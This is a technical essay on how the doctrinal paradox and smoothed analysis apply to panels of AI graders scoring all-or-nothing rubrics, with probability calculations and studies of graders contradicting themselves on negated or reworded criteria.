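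List's threshold approaches 1 as the rubric gets longer. It is 0.871 for the shortest rubrics in ShellBench, 0.948 for the longest, and 0.988 for the takeover memo in Harvey's benchmark, which has 57 criteria. Graders that are right 98 per cent of the time would still fall below the threshold for that memo, and the majority votes of a panel of three would contradict each other on 70 per cent of memos that met every criterion.

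In a panel of fixed size, the probability of the paradox rises as premises are added, but only up to a point. For three graders with an accuracy of 0.9, it peaks at 54 per cent with 16 premises and then declines. The decline reflects more grading errors. With more premises, a majority is more likely to reject at least one by mistake, and a panel that wrongly rejects both a premise and the conclusion is consistent.

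Suppose three graders each have a small error rate *e* = 1 − *c*. The paradox requires at least two mistakes, made by different graders on different premises. There are three ways to choose the two graders and *k*(*k* − 1) ways to assign them different premises, so the probability is about 3*k*(*k* − 1)*e*². With ten premises and an error rate of 1 per cent, this approximation gives 2.7 per cent, while the exact figure is 2.3 per cent. Doubling the length of a rubric therefore has about the same effect as doubling the graders' error rate, as long as *k* × *e* is small.

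One measurement gives a sense of where AI graders stand relative to the thresholds. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, compares an AI grader with two human reviewers on 200 yes-or-no verdicts, each on a single criterion. The AI grader agreed with one reviewer 89.5 per cent of the time and with the other 87.0 per cent. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, since the two reviewers agreed with each other only 94.5 per cent of the time and one of them must have been wrong in the other cases. If we take the AI grader's agreement rates as rough values of *c*, the paradox would disappear from large panels with up to four premises at 87.0 per cent, or up to six at 89.5 per cent, and would become certain with more.

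List suggested that the paradox "may be quite likely" because groups of middling competence seem common. With two premises, his argument requires accuracy below 0.707, which looks too pessimistic for a current AI grader on a well-written criterion. With seven or eight premises, accuracy only has to be below about 0.91. His conclusion is therefore much more plausible for the long all-or-nothing rubrics in current benchmarks than for the two-issue court case that inspired it, provided the graders' errors are as independent as he assumed.

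### A comparison with voting cycles

List also compared the doctrinal paradox with Condorcet's voting cycles. In a large group, small differences in probability can make either paradox certain or impossible. The two differ when members are only slightly better than chance. For cycles, List assumed that one option is correct and that each voter is somewhat more likely to rank it first than any other. As the group grows, the correct option eventually beats every rival, and the chance of a cycle tends to zero. The doctrinal paradox instead becomes certain in a large group when members are slightly better than chance on each of several true premises.

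List cites a real-world example from a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California. Voters decided three related environmental proposals, and the winning combination, two accepted and one rejected, had the support of less than 6 per cent of the sampled voters. That combination would presumably have lost a separate vote on it as a package. List calls the evidence anecdotal, and it is even weaker as a guide to grading, because no such vote was held and voters choosing policies are at least partly expressing preferences rather than judgments. The case does show that a set of majority verdicts can have very few supporters.

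### Answers that fail a criterion

The high figures above are all for answers that meet every premise. Suppose instead that an answer meets P but not Q. A grader now accepts Q only by mistake, with probability 1 − *c*, and the formula becomes

M*ₙ*(*c*) × M*ₙ*(1 − *c*) − M*ₙ*(*c*(1 − *c*)).

If an answer meets P but not Q, the probability of the paradox for three graders with an accuracy of 0.8 is 2.5 per cent, a quarter of the figure for an answer that meets both. If the answer meets neither premise, it is 0.6 per cent. The paradox requires a majority for every premise, so most of the panel must wrongly accept Q, which is unlikely with three graders and less likely with more. List proves that if at least one premise is false, the probability of the paradox tends to zero as the panel grows, for any accuracy above one half.

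The difference is greatest for long rubrics. Three graders with an accuracy of 0.9 produce the paradox on 47.3 per cent of answers that meet all ten criteria, but on only 1.7 per cent of answers that meet nine. How often a developer encounters the paradox therefore depends on how good the answers are. Koc and colleagues found that the share of attempts that met every criterion ranged from 18.8 per cent for the weakest model to 62.5 per cent for the strongest. If a panel replaced their single grader, the paradox would occur more often in the strongest model's results than in the weakest model's, even with the same graders and rubrics.

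When the criteria in a rubric are faults, List's results hold with every verdict reversed. The paradox is then frequent when the answer has none of the faults, so it mainly affects good answers whether the criteria are requirements or faults.

Lenient graders can produce the paradox more often on answers that fail a criterion, an exception that a single accuracy figure can hide. The AI grader in *BLUEX v2* erred mainly by marking a criterion as met when the human reviewers had marked it unmet. Such a grader is more accurate on criteria that an answer meets than on those it fails. If three graders each accept 95 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets and 30 per cent of those it doesn't, then with two premises the paradox occurs on 1.2 per cent of answers that meet both and 1.7 per cent of answers that meet only one.

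The probability of the paradox also depends on the pass mark. Take three criteria and three graders with an accuracy of 0.8, and assume that the answer meets all three criteria. If a pass requires all three, the chance of the paradox is 20.1 per cent. If it requires only two, the chance drops to 2.4 per cent, because a grader can make one mistake and still pass the answer. (The general expression for accuracy *c* is 36*c*⁴(1 − *c*)⁴, counting clashes in both directions.) But with the same pass mark, the chance is 9.7 per cent for an answer that meets exactly two criteria, because one wrong "no" is enough to turn a grader's pass into a fail.

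Under an all-or-nothing rule, a grader who wrongly marks one criterion as unmet will fail even a perfect answer. Lowering the pass mark moves the risk of the paradox from perfect answers to borderline ones, so the overall reduction depends on how many answers lie near the new mark.

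## Smoothed analysis: the paradox when graders differ and only the noise is random

List's calculation assumes that every grader has the same four probabilities. That suits several runs of one model, but a developer may combine models from different companies, and one of them may regularly reject a claim that the others accept. Smoothed analysis allows for such differences by letting an imaginary adversary choose how each grader tends to judge an answer, within fixed limits, and leaving only the remaining variation to chance.

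### Where the method comes from

Computer scientists developed smoothed analysis to explain why some algorithms are fast in practice despite having very slow worst cases. One example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947 for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. On specially constructed problems, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so a worst-case analysis makes it look useless. Its average running time over random problems is much shorter, but Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, objected that random problems may bear little resemblance to the ones people need to solve.

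Their solution combines the two kinds of analysis. An adversary picks the input *x*, and chance then adds a small disturbance. The smoothed complexity is the average running time for the adversary's most damaging choice:

max over *x* of the average of *C*(*x* + *σg*),

where *C* is the running time, *g* is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and *σ* sets the size of the noise relative to the input. If *σ* is zero, this is the worst case. If *σ* is very large, the noise swamps the input and the result is an ordinary average. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time that is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/*σ*. The bad inputs exist, but a small disturbance nearly always moves the problem away from them. The survey *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* explains the name with a picture: plot the running time over all inputs, average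 each point with its close neighbours so that narrow spikes flatten out, and take the highest peak that remains.

Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, applied smoothed analysis to voting. The adversary chooses the voters' underlying opinions, however closely correlated, and independent noise then turns each opinion into a vote. Xia proved that the likelihood of a Condorcet cycle either shrinks exponentially as voters are added or does not vanish. Xia was interested in AI systems that make many low-stakes group decisions, where how often a paradox occurs matters more than whether it can occur.

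### An adversary chooses the graders

Liu and Xia then applied the framework to the doctrinal paradox, in the 2021 paper that settled List's borderline cases. The official version, with the same theorem, appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings as Liu and Xia (2022), *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*. Its title uses "semi-random" instead of "smoothed", following a change of vocabulary in Xia's other work that Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) mention in a footnote to *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas keep "smoothed" for a narrower model, in which the same pattern of noise surrounds every starting vote. The 2022 text also connects the paradox to "responsibility voids", outcomes for which no individual member of a group is morally responsible. A workshop version, *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, has different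 numbers in one example. From here on, "smoothed likelihood" covers all the versions.

Let Π be the set of verdict distributions that the adversary may use. The adversary assigns one of them, *πⱼ*, to each grader *j*, and may use the same one more than once. Each grader then draws a verdict set from its own distribution, independently of the others. Liu and Xia define two quantities:

highest smoothed likelihood = max over (*π*₁, …, *πₙ*) in Πⁿ of the probability of the paradox,

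lowest smoothed likelihood = min over (*π*₁, …, *πₙ*) in Πⁿ of the probability of the paradox.

The paradox is rare under every assignment the adversary could choose if its highest probability is small, and common under every assignment if its lowest probability is large.

In a panel of AI graders, a distribution describes how one grader tends to judge one particular answer, and the noise is what changes on a rerun. Suppose a developer runs a grader on the same answer 1,000 times, and it accepts both premises 850 times and returns each of the other three verdict sets 50 times. We can say that this grader leans towards accepting both. Another grader might lean towards accepting only P, with the same amount of noise. If Π contains one such distribution for each of the four verdict sets, the definitions give these figures for a panel of three under "R if and only if P and Q":

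| Graders' leanings | Chance of the paradox (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One towards both, one towards only P, one towards only Q | 62.1 |
| All three towards both | 1.3 |
| All three towards neither | 0.08 |

The top row is the highest smoothed likelihood for this set and the bottom row is the lowest. The calculation for the top row is 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.05³. The first term is the chance that all three graders follow their leanings, and the small remaining terms cover cases where they swap verdict sets. Three graders with identical distributions can't exceed 22.2 per cent. The adversary far exceeds that by choosing three graders that reliably disagree.

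The assumption of independent noise can hold for AI graders even when they tend to make the same mistakes. If an answer contains a false claim that most language models treat as true, several graders will make the same mistake. In a model with independent mistakes and one accuracy figure for all answers, that agreement could only be a coincidence. Liu and Xia's model includes the shared tendency in the distributions, and only the variation between runs on the same answer has to be independent. Separate calls to a language model normally meet this requirement because they use separate random draws. The assumption would fail if the graders saw each other's verdicts before voting, or if the software gave them all the same randomly chosen wording of a criterion. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) relaxes the model by adding a second adversary that may alter a fixed share of the votes after the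 noise. That paper is about elections, but its model would also describe a panel in which faulty software overwrites some verdicts.

### The theorem

The theorem applies to any connection rule that derives one conclusion from *k* logically independent premises, and to any quota rule. A quota rule gives each criterion *i* a threshold *qᵢ*. If *nᵢ* of the *n* graders mark the criterion met, the panel accepts it when *nᵢ* > *qᵢn* and rejects it when *nᵢ* < *qᵢn*. A preset tie-break decides when *nᵢ* = *qᵢn*. Majority voting is the quota rule with every threshold set to one half.

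Π must be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and strictly positive, meaning that for some fixed *ε* > 0, every distribution in Π gives every verdict set a probability of at least *ε*. No grader is then certain to return, or to avoid, a particular verdict set.

Liu and Xia prove that the highest smoothed likelihood always has one of four sizes:

- It is zero if no combination of *n* verdict sets breaks the connection rule. A panel of one is the simplest case.
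- It is exponentially small in *n* if the paradox is possible but every average distribution the adversary can create points clearly to a consistent result. The average distribution is the mean of the distributions assigned to the graders.
- It is of order *n*^(−1/2) if some average does not, but the conclusion is equivalent to a single premise, or to its negation, and the two have matching thresholds. The paradox then requires an exact tie.
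- In all other cases it stays above some fixed positive number, however large the panel becomes.

The lowest smoothed likelihood has the same four possible sizes. It is exponentially small under a weaker condition, because the adversary now wants consistency and needs only one average that clearly gives a consistent result.

To state this formally, let CH(Π) be the convex hull of Π, which is the set of all weighted averages of its distributions. An outcome is a list of the panel's verdicts on all the criteria. For a distribution *π* in CH(Π), let *E*(*π*) be the set of outcomes that some panel of *n* graders can produce and that agree with *π* on every criterion where *π* is not exactly at the threshold. If *π* gives P a 50 per cent chance under majority voting, for example, *E*(*π*) may include outcomes that accept P and outcomes that reject it. The theorem then reads as follows, with each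 row applying only if the rows above it do not:

| Size | Condition for the highest likelihood | Condition for the lowest likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *κ*₁: every set of *n* votes gives an outcome that obeys the rule | *κ*₁ |
| exp(−Θ(*n*)) | *κ*₂: for all *π* in CH(Π), every outcome in *E*(*π*) obeys the rule | *κ*₃: for at least one *π* in CH(Π), every outcome in *E*(*π*) obeys the rule |
| Θ(*n*^(−1/2)) | *κ*₄: R is equivalent to premise *i* and *q*_R = *qᵢ*, or R is equivalent to "not *i*" and *q*_R = 1 − *qᵢ* | *κ*₄ |
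| Θ(1) | otherwise | otherwise |

The symbol Θ gives a rate up to constant factors. For example, Θ(*n*^(−1/2)) means that the likelihood lies between two fixed multiples of 1/√*n*, which the theorem does not specify.

### Why the average distribution decides

As in List's model, the share of a large panel that returns each verdict set is close to the probability of that set, now averaged over the graders. The typical gap shrinks like 1/√*n*. The standard deviation is at most 5 votes with 100 graders (5 per cent of the panel) and at most 50 votes with 10,000 (0.5 per cent).

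If the average is well inside the range of consistent outcomes, the probability of a paradox shrinks exponentially as the panel grows, while well inside the paradoxical range a paradox becomes almost certain. If the average is on the boundary, random variation can put the votes on either side, and the probability depends on how much of the space next to the boundary is paradoxical.

With two premises, the proof represents each panel as a point whose coordinates are the numbers of graders returning each of the four verdict sets. Since these numbers add up to *n*, all the possible points lie in a tetrahedron. For each criterion, a flat surface through the tetrahedron separates the panels that accept it by majority vote from those that reject it. The paradoxical region consists of the points on the "accept" side for P and Q and on the "reject" side for R, so it is a polyhedron, a solid with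 flat faces.

In the general case, Liu and Xia define one polyhedron for each inconsistent outcome. Each face comes from a list of weights, *qᵢ* − 1 for the verdict sets that accept criterion *i* and *qᵢ* for the others. Adding up the counts with these weights gives *qᵢn* − *nᵢ*, which is negative exactly when the criterion passes its threshold. For P under majority voting, the weights are −½ for "both" and "only P", and ½ for "only Q" and "neither". The smoothed likelihood is the probability that a random point lands in one of the polyhedra. In *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020), Xia had already worked out how quickly such probabilities shrink. The rest of the proof translates the conditions of that result into *κ*₁ to *κ*₄.

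### When the likelihood shrinks like 1/√n

If a fair coin is tossed *n* times, the probability of exactly *n*/2 heads shrinks at the rate 1/√*n*. For the paradox to become rarer at this rate, the paradoxical region next to the average must be so thin that the votes have to land on an exact tie. This cannot happen for the "and" rule with majority voting, because its paradoxical region fills one eighth of the tetrahedron as the panel grows. List found the same limit by weighting every set of vote counts equally.

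A short argument shows which connection rules can produce a sheet. Write 1 for "met" and 0 for "unmet". The region can be that thin only if the votes on the premises fix the number of votes for the conclusion, at least in combination. This requires a formula of the type

R = *a* + *b*₁P + *b*₂Q + …

that holds for every verdict set. Suppose that *b*₁ and *b*₂ are both different from zero. Changing P from 0 to 1 then always changes R by *b*₁, whatever the verdict on Q. Since R can only be 0 or 1, *b*₁ must be 1 or −1, and the same is true of *b*₂. But the four combinations of P and Q then give at least three different values of R, and only two are available. The conclusion can therefore depend on only one premise, which makes it equivalent to that premise or to its negation. (A conclusion that is always true or always false is a trivial exception.)

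The thresholds must match too. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, R is equivalent to P, but P needs 25 per cent of the votes and R needs 65 per cent. With 100 graders, any number of "met" votes from 25 to 64 makes the panel accept P and reject R. A large panel whose average share of "met" votes lies between the two thresholds is almost certain to contradict itself.

A rubric that really combines criteria, with an "and", an "or" or a pass mark of two out of three, therefore never falls into the *n*^(−1/2) case. When the paradox is possible, its smoothed likelihood is either exponentially small or stays above a positive constant. Flanigan and colleagues found a similar contrast between the standard requirements for voting rules. Noise removes failures that occur only on or near a tie, but has little effect on those that fill a large connected region, because the adversary can start from the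 middle of that region.

### The paper's examples with three graders

Liu and Xia illustrate the exponentially small and the constant case with two distributions each, for the "and" rule and majority voting. The table adds the probability for three graders with the same distribution, from the three-grader formula for List's model. All figures are in per cent. (The paper lists the four probabilities in the opposite order, so the first row appears there as (0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.64) and the last as (0.04, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32).)

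| Both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 graders | As the panel grows |
|---|---|---|
| 64 / 12 / 12 / 12 | 5.5 | exponentially small |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 4.2 | exponentially small |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9.4 | tends to 25 |
| 32 / 32 / 32 / 4 | 19.7 | tends to 100 |

The top two rows form one allowed set. Whatever mix of them the adversary chooses, a grader accepts each premise with an average probability of 76 to 80 per cent and the conclusion with 64 to 70 per cent. These probabilities are all well above one half, so the highest and lowest likelihoods of the paradox are both exponentially small.

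For panels of ordinary size, that classification is misleading. If every grader has the distribution in the first row, the chance of the paradox rises from 5.5 per cent with three graders to 8.9 per cent with five and 11.3 per cent with nine. It is still 11.0 per cent with 13, and falls below 5.5 per cent only at about 31. The theorem is correct that the chance eventually declines, but a developer who expanded a panel from three graders to nine for that reason would roughly double the frequency of the paradox.

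The bottom two rows form the other allowed set. If the adversary uses only the uniform distribution, the average is on the boundary and List's limit of 25 per cent applies. Giving any fixed share of graders the last distribution moves the average into the paradoxical region. The highest and lowest likelihoods of the paradox are 19.7 and 9.4 per cent for three graders, and neither approaches zero as the panel grows.

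Panels with an even number of graders can tie, and Liu and Xia's examples break ties in favour of the premises and against the conclusion. With two graders, this makes four of the ten possible sets of counts paradoxical, although the paper lists only one. For example, if one grader accepts everything and the other rejects everything, all three criteria tie, so P and Q are accepted but R is rejected. If both graders have the distribution in the first row, the chance of the paradox is 49 per cent, nine times the figure for three graders. Resolving every tie as "unmet" would prevent the paradox in a panel of two, since each criterion would then need both votes.

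The example for the *n*^(−1/2) case also depends on ties. R is equivalent to P, a tie counts as "met" for P and "unmet" for R, and the adversary can choose between harsh graders, which accept P 10 per cent of the time, and lenient ones, which accept it 70 per cent of the time. An odd panel has no ties, so the likelihood of a contradiction is zero. In an even panel, the adversary can make a third of the graders harsh and the rest lenient, so that the average acceptance rate is 50 per cent. The chance of an exact tie is then about 0.97/√*n*, or roughly 10 per cent with 100 graders and 5 per cent with 400. To minimise the likelihood, the adversary makes all the graders harsh, and a tie becomes exponentially unlikely. Duplicate criteria can cause a contradiction after all, but only when the panel is even and the criteria break ties differently.

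### Simulations and a test for the conditions

Liu and Xia checked the theorem by simulating these examples. For each way of assigning distributions to graders, they ran one million independent trials and recorded how often the votes were inconsistent. They took the largest and smallest frequencies as estimates of the two smoothed likelihoods. They repeated this for panel sizes up to about 100 graders. With a million trials, the standard error of each frequency is at most 0.05 percentage points. The estimates followed the predicted curves. Liu and Xia also report simulations with three premises.

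All the simulated votes came from the distributions in the model, so the results support the mathematics but are not evidence about the distributions of real graders' votes. Liu and Xia note that empirical work has lacked data because the usual settings for judgment aggregation, such as courts, make few decisions and keep much of the process private. With AI graders, a developer can collect this data by running the same panel on thousands of answers and storing every verdict.

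For a given rubric and allowed set, a computer can check which of the four cases applies. Liu and Xia turn the conditions into linear programs, and the test for *κ*₁ also requires whole-number solutions. (The paper states this test the wrong way round. A solution means that a paradox is possible, so *κ*₁ fails.) The running time is polynomial in the number of verdict sets, but *k* premises allow 2*ᵏ* of them. Ten criteria give 1,024 verdict sets, and the 57 criteria in Harvey's takeover memo give about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, far too many to list.

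For an all-or-nothing rubric under majority voting, a developer can estimate the graders' average probability of accepting each criterion from their verdicts, then apply List's inequalities to those averages. This avoids listing every verdict set.

### Several models or several runs of one

In a large panel, the result depends on the graders' average distribution, but in a small one it also depends on how the graders differ. The three graders in the earlier table that lean towards "both", "only P" and "only Q" give each of these verdict sets an average probability of 31.7 per cent, and "neither" 5 per cent. Their chance of producing the paradox is 62.1 per cent, whereas three runs of one model with that average distribution would have a 19.1 per cent chance. In a large panel of either type, the paradox would be almost certain.

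Differences between graders can also protect a panel from the paradox. Suppose five graders judge an answer, and each would give the same verdicts every time. Two accept only P, one accepts only Q, one accepts both premises and one accepts neither. The panel then always accepts P by three votes to two and rejects Q and R, which is consistent. Five runs of a single model with the same average distribution of verdicts would produce the paradox 13.4 per cent of the time. So the theorem gives no general reason to prefer one kind of panel to the other when there are only three or five votes.

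Liu and Xia acknowledge that panels in some classical applications are small, but argue that technology will soon allow much larger ones. Extra votes do cost less from AI graders than from judges or jurors. But grading the takeover memo with 100 graders would take 5,700 calls if the pipeline made a separate call for each grader on each criterion, and current panels return a handful of votes.

### Graders with very little noise

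Liu and Xia, citing Xia's earlier argument about elections, consider strict positivity a mild assumption for human voters. It is more doubtful for AI graders. A developer can set a language model to produce its most probable output at every step, and the model may then return the same verdicts on nearly every run, leaving some verdict sets with a probability at or near zero.

The theorem can fail when graders are perfectly repeatable. In the example where R is equivalent to P and the tie-breaks differ, if half the graders in an even panel always accept P and the other half always reject it, every vote is tied and every result is inconsistent. The likelihood of the paradox is then 100 per cent for every even panel, instead of shrinking like 1/√*n* as the theorem predicts. Low noise also makes the paradox more likely in the worst case for three graders, where one leans towards "both", one towards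 "only P" and one towards "only Q". If each departs from its usual verdict set only 3 per cent of the time, divided equally among the other three sets, the paradox occurs on 91.3 per cent of runs, so rerunning the panel would usually reproduce the contradiction.

A tiny positive probability satisfies the assumption but may make the rates uninformative. Flanigan and colleagues note that the known upper bounds for several requirements on voting rules contain a hidden factor of 1/*m*^(3/2), where *m* is the smallest probability that the noise gives to any vote. They think tiny values of *m* are the most realistic, because a small shock rarely reverses a voter's whole ranking. The bounds may therefore guarantee little without an enormous number of voters. The exact factor may not apply to rubrics, but the same difficulty does. A grader that is confident about ten criteria will hardly ever reverse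 all ten verdicts on a rerun. Ten criteria also allow 1,024 possible verdict sets, so the smallest probability can't be more than about 0.1 per cent, however the noise is distributed.

The theorem doesn't cover rubrics with gates, because it assumes that every combination of verdicts on the premises is possible. If a grader can accept an email address only after accepting the paper it belongs to, then no grader can reject the paper and accept the address. Liu and Xia list removing strict positivity and extending the theorem to more complicated sets of propositions among their open questions, and neither appears to have a published solution.

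They also ask for smoothed versions of the impossibility theorems, which would apply to methods of combining judgments in general. The closest existing results assume that every combination of votes is equally likely. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), for example, studies methods that are consistent and decide each criterion separately for almost all combinations of votes. It proves approximate impossibility theorems for conclusions that are an "and" or an "exclusive or" of several premises. The assumption of equally likely votes fits a grading panel poorly, because it means that each grader tosses a coin on each premise.

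### From extreme cases to real answers

The smoothed likelihoods only bound how often the paradox occurs over a whole set of answers, which is what a developer wants to know. If the graders' distributions on every answer belong to Π, the overall frequency lies between the lowest and highest likelihoods. For three graders and the allowed set in the top two rows of the examples, these limits are 4.2 and 5.5 per cent, a range narrow enough to be useful, but for the set with four leanings they are 0.08 and 62.1 per cent.

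The limits are that far apart because the adversary chooses the least favourable combination of graders on every answer. Real graders may split three ways on a few difficult answers and agree on the rest. Suppose the graders have the three different leanings on 2 per cent of answers and all lean towards "both" on the other 98 per cent. The paradox would then occur on about 2.5 per cent of all answers, and the difficult 2 per cent would account for half of those cases. To estimate the real rate, a developer would have to run each grader several times on a sample of answers, calculate the probability of the paradox for each answer, and average the results.

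## Graders that contradict themselves

List's model and the smoothed analysis both assume that every grader obeys the connection rule. An AI grader often can't ensure this, because when a pipeline uses a separate call for each criterion, the grader judges R without seeing its verdicts on P and Q. It can therefore find an answer fully supported in one call, complete in another, and unacceptable in the third.

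If a panel's verdicts break the rule, the vote may have combined consistent verdict sets into an inconsistent one, which is the doctrinal paradox, or individual graders may have contradicted themselves. When every grader is consistent, a majority for R means there are also majorities for P and Q, so a panel that accepts R but rejects P must include a grader that contradicted itself. If a panel accepts P and Q but rejects R, either cause is possible, and the developer has to check each grader's verdict set to find out which.

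### The effect of separate calls

Suppose an answer meets P and Q, and therefore R. A grader judges each criterion in its own call with accuracy *c*, and its mistakes in the three calls are independent. Let *e* = 1 − *c*. Exactly one mistake, on any criterion, always produces a contradiction, and this has probability 3*c*²*e*. Two mistakes produce one only if they are on P and Q, because the grader then accepts R after rejecting both premises. This has probability *ce*². A grader that gets all three criteria wrong is consistent. So

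probability of a self-contradiction = 3*c*²*e* + *ce*².

A grader with an accuracy of 0.8 contradicts itself on 41.6 per cent of such answers. The majority votes on the three criteria are also independent of each other, so the formula works for a panel if we replace *c* with M*ₙ*(*c*), the probability that the majority is right. The next table compares these panels with two others, in per cent. In all of them, graders judge P and Q with an accuracy of 0.8.

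| Graders | R in its own call, accuracy 0.8 | R deduced from the grader's own P and Q | R in its own call, accuracy 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 | 0 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 37.6 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 21.3 |

The middle column shows List's model, in which every grader is consistent. These panels contradict themselves less often than those in the first column when they have up to five graders, and more often when they have seven or nine.

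The reversal comes from the vote on R. A grader that deduces R accepts it only 64 per cent of the time, so a majority of nine such graders gets R right in 81.1 per cent of votes. Graders that judge R separately, with an accuracy of 0.8, in effect give the panel extra evidence about R. A majority of nine is then right 98.0 per cent of the time on each criterion, and three correct majorities can't contradict each other.

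That advantage disappears if the third call is no better than the deduction. To decide whether an answer is acceptable, a grader may have to check its support and completeness again. If the grader is as accurate the second time and its errors are independent of the first ones, it accepts R with probability 0.64. The last column uses this probability.

List remarked that excluding inconsistent individuals makes collective inconsistency less likely. This holds for a panel of any size if its graders are equally accurate on every criterion. Let *B* be the probability that both premises win their votes and *r* the probability that R does. The probability of a contradiction is *B* − *r* for consistent graders and *B*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *B*)*r* for graders that judge each criterion independently. The second probability exceeds the first by 2*r*(1 − *B*), which is never negative. But the remark fails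 when the developer makes graders consistent by replacing a good separate verdict on R with one deduced from two fallible verdicts on the premises.

The difference can be very large for long rubrics. With ten premises and an accuracy of 0.9 in every call, including the one about the conclusion, separate calls produce contradictions 62.1 per cent of the time for a single grader, 26.1 per cent for a panel of three and 1.0 per cent for a panel of nine. For consistent graders, the figures are 0, 47.3 and 82.2 per cent. The comparison favours separate calls because it assumes that a grader can judge whether an answer meets all ten requirements as reliably as it can judge one.

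A developer could also exclude inconsistent graders by discarding every verdict set that breaks the rule and running the grader again. With the accuracy of 0.8 from the first column, 51.2 per cent of all verdict sets are entirely correct, compared with 87.7 per cent of those that obey the rule. If panels used only sets that obey the rule, a panel of three would contradict itself on 1.6 per cent of answers and a panel of nine on 0.2 per cent. List's remark holds easily here, but the developer has to discard four verdict sets in ten.

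Very few of the contradictions in the first column are instances of the doctrinal paradox. A panel of three graders breaks the rule on 26.0 per cent of answers, including just 0.3 per cent where every grader obeyed it. On 17.7 per cent, the panel accepts R and rejects a premise, a result that consistent graders could never produce. Panels also contradict themselves on weaker answers more often than in List's model. If an answer meets P but not Q, a panel of three graders with separate calls contradicts itself 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for consistent graders.

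All these figures hold only if a grader's mistakes are independent. A grader that overlooks an invented statistic when judging P will probably overlook it again when judging R, and the two matching mistakes leave its verdicts consistent. So 41.6 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low for a grader of that accuracy.

### Tests with equivalent and reversed criteria

The easiest way to measure self-contradiction is to give a grader two criteria with the same meaning. By Grandi's theorem, majority voting can't cause a contradiction between the verdicts on those two criteria.

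Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for judging a helper's behaviour in emotional-support conversations. Each had four versions: a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a requirement with a condition, and the same requirement phrased with an exception instead. Six inexpensive models judged 60 conversations and 144 short constructed cases, using Korean and English rubrics, and never received two versions of a criterion in the same call. They gave different verdicts to the plain and negated versions in 12.1 per cent of cases with English rubrics and 14.1 per cent with Korean ones. The condition and exception versions received different verdicts in 11.0 per cent of cases with English rubrics and 14.9 per cent with Korean ones. At least one verdict in each of these conflicting pairs must be wrong.

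Two independent verdicts, each with an accuracy of 0.8, would differ 32 per cent of the time. The measured rates would fit an accuracy of about 0.93, or a lower accuracy with mistakes that tend to affect both versions. This comparison is rough because the models could also answer "not applicable". At an accuracy of 0.93, the separate-call formula implies that one grader would contradict itself on 18.6 per cent of answers and a panel of three on 4.1 per cent. For a panel of three consistent graders, the figure is 2.2 per cent.

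Contradiction rates differed widely between models. On the constructed cases with Korean rubrics, the combined rate for plain and negated versions and for conditions and exceptions ranged from 3.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that Han and Kim ran with reasoning on, had rates between 0 and 3.5 per cent, depending on the kind of pair. They caution that either its size or its reasoning could explain its consistency, and that Claude wrote all the test materials.

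Some of these contradictions would remain however many times the grader was rerun. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always repeated its own verdicts, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, yet it contradicted itself on 11.5 per cent of the equivalent pairs in the constructed cases with Korean rubrics. A majority vote over several runs of one model removes random mistakes but keeps those the model makes every time. The fall from 41.6 to 5.7 per cent in the table therefore requires graders that make different mistakes, but models from different companies often make the same ones.

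Reversing a criterion's meaning should reverse the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical conversations in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They kept each answer fixed, had one model rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite, and used another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the grader. The verdict changed in only 16.8 per cent of cases for answers by one model and 32.2 per cent for answers by another. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the grader is small and old and because opposite criteria aren't always strict negations. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug neither recommends it nor advises against it, so a consistent grader could mark both criteria unmet.

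Language models have long contradicted themselves when a statement is negated. In an example from the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The wording of the question can contribute. For example, "Is it not probable that …?" can sound like an invitation to say yes (*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, 2026).

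Graders can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares the scores a model gives two answers separately with its choice when it sees them side by side. Models often chose the answer they had scored lower, and did so more often when they didn't write an explanation first. Comparable measurements seem to be missing for "and" rules, where a grader judges two premises and their conclusion in separate calls, so the rates for reworded criteria are only an indirect guide.

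### When the explanation contradicts the verdict

A grader can also contradict itself within one call, by giving an explanation that doesn't support its verdict. This matters to a developer who reads the explanations to find out why a panel accepted every premise and rejected the conclusion.

In one of Han and Kim's cases, a negatively worded criterion required that the counsellor not end the conversation without a summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but it applied the rule backwards and marked the criterion as violated.

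In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited explanations more systematically. Two models graded answers to medical and scientific questions, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each explanation supported its verdict. The audit applied an "and" rule within each criterion, so an explanation had to support every required part to justify "met" but only had to identify one missing part to justify "unmet". In seven of eight settings, explanations written after the verdict supported it more often than explanations written before it.

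That result doesn't necessarily favour asking for the verdict first. A model that gives its verdict first can write an explanation to fit it, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that graders' explanations are rationalisations after the fact. An explanation that matches the verdict more closely may therefore be less useful as a check on it.

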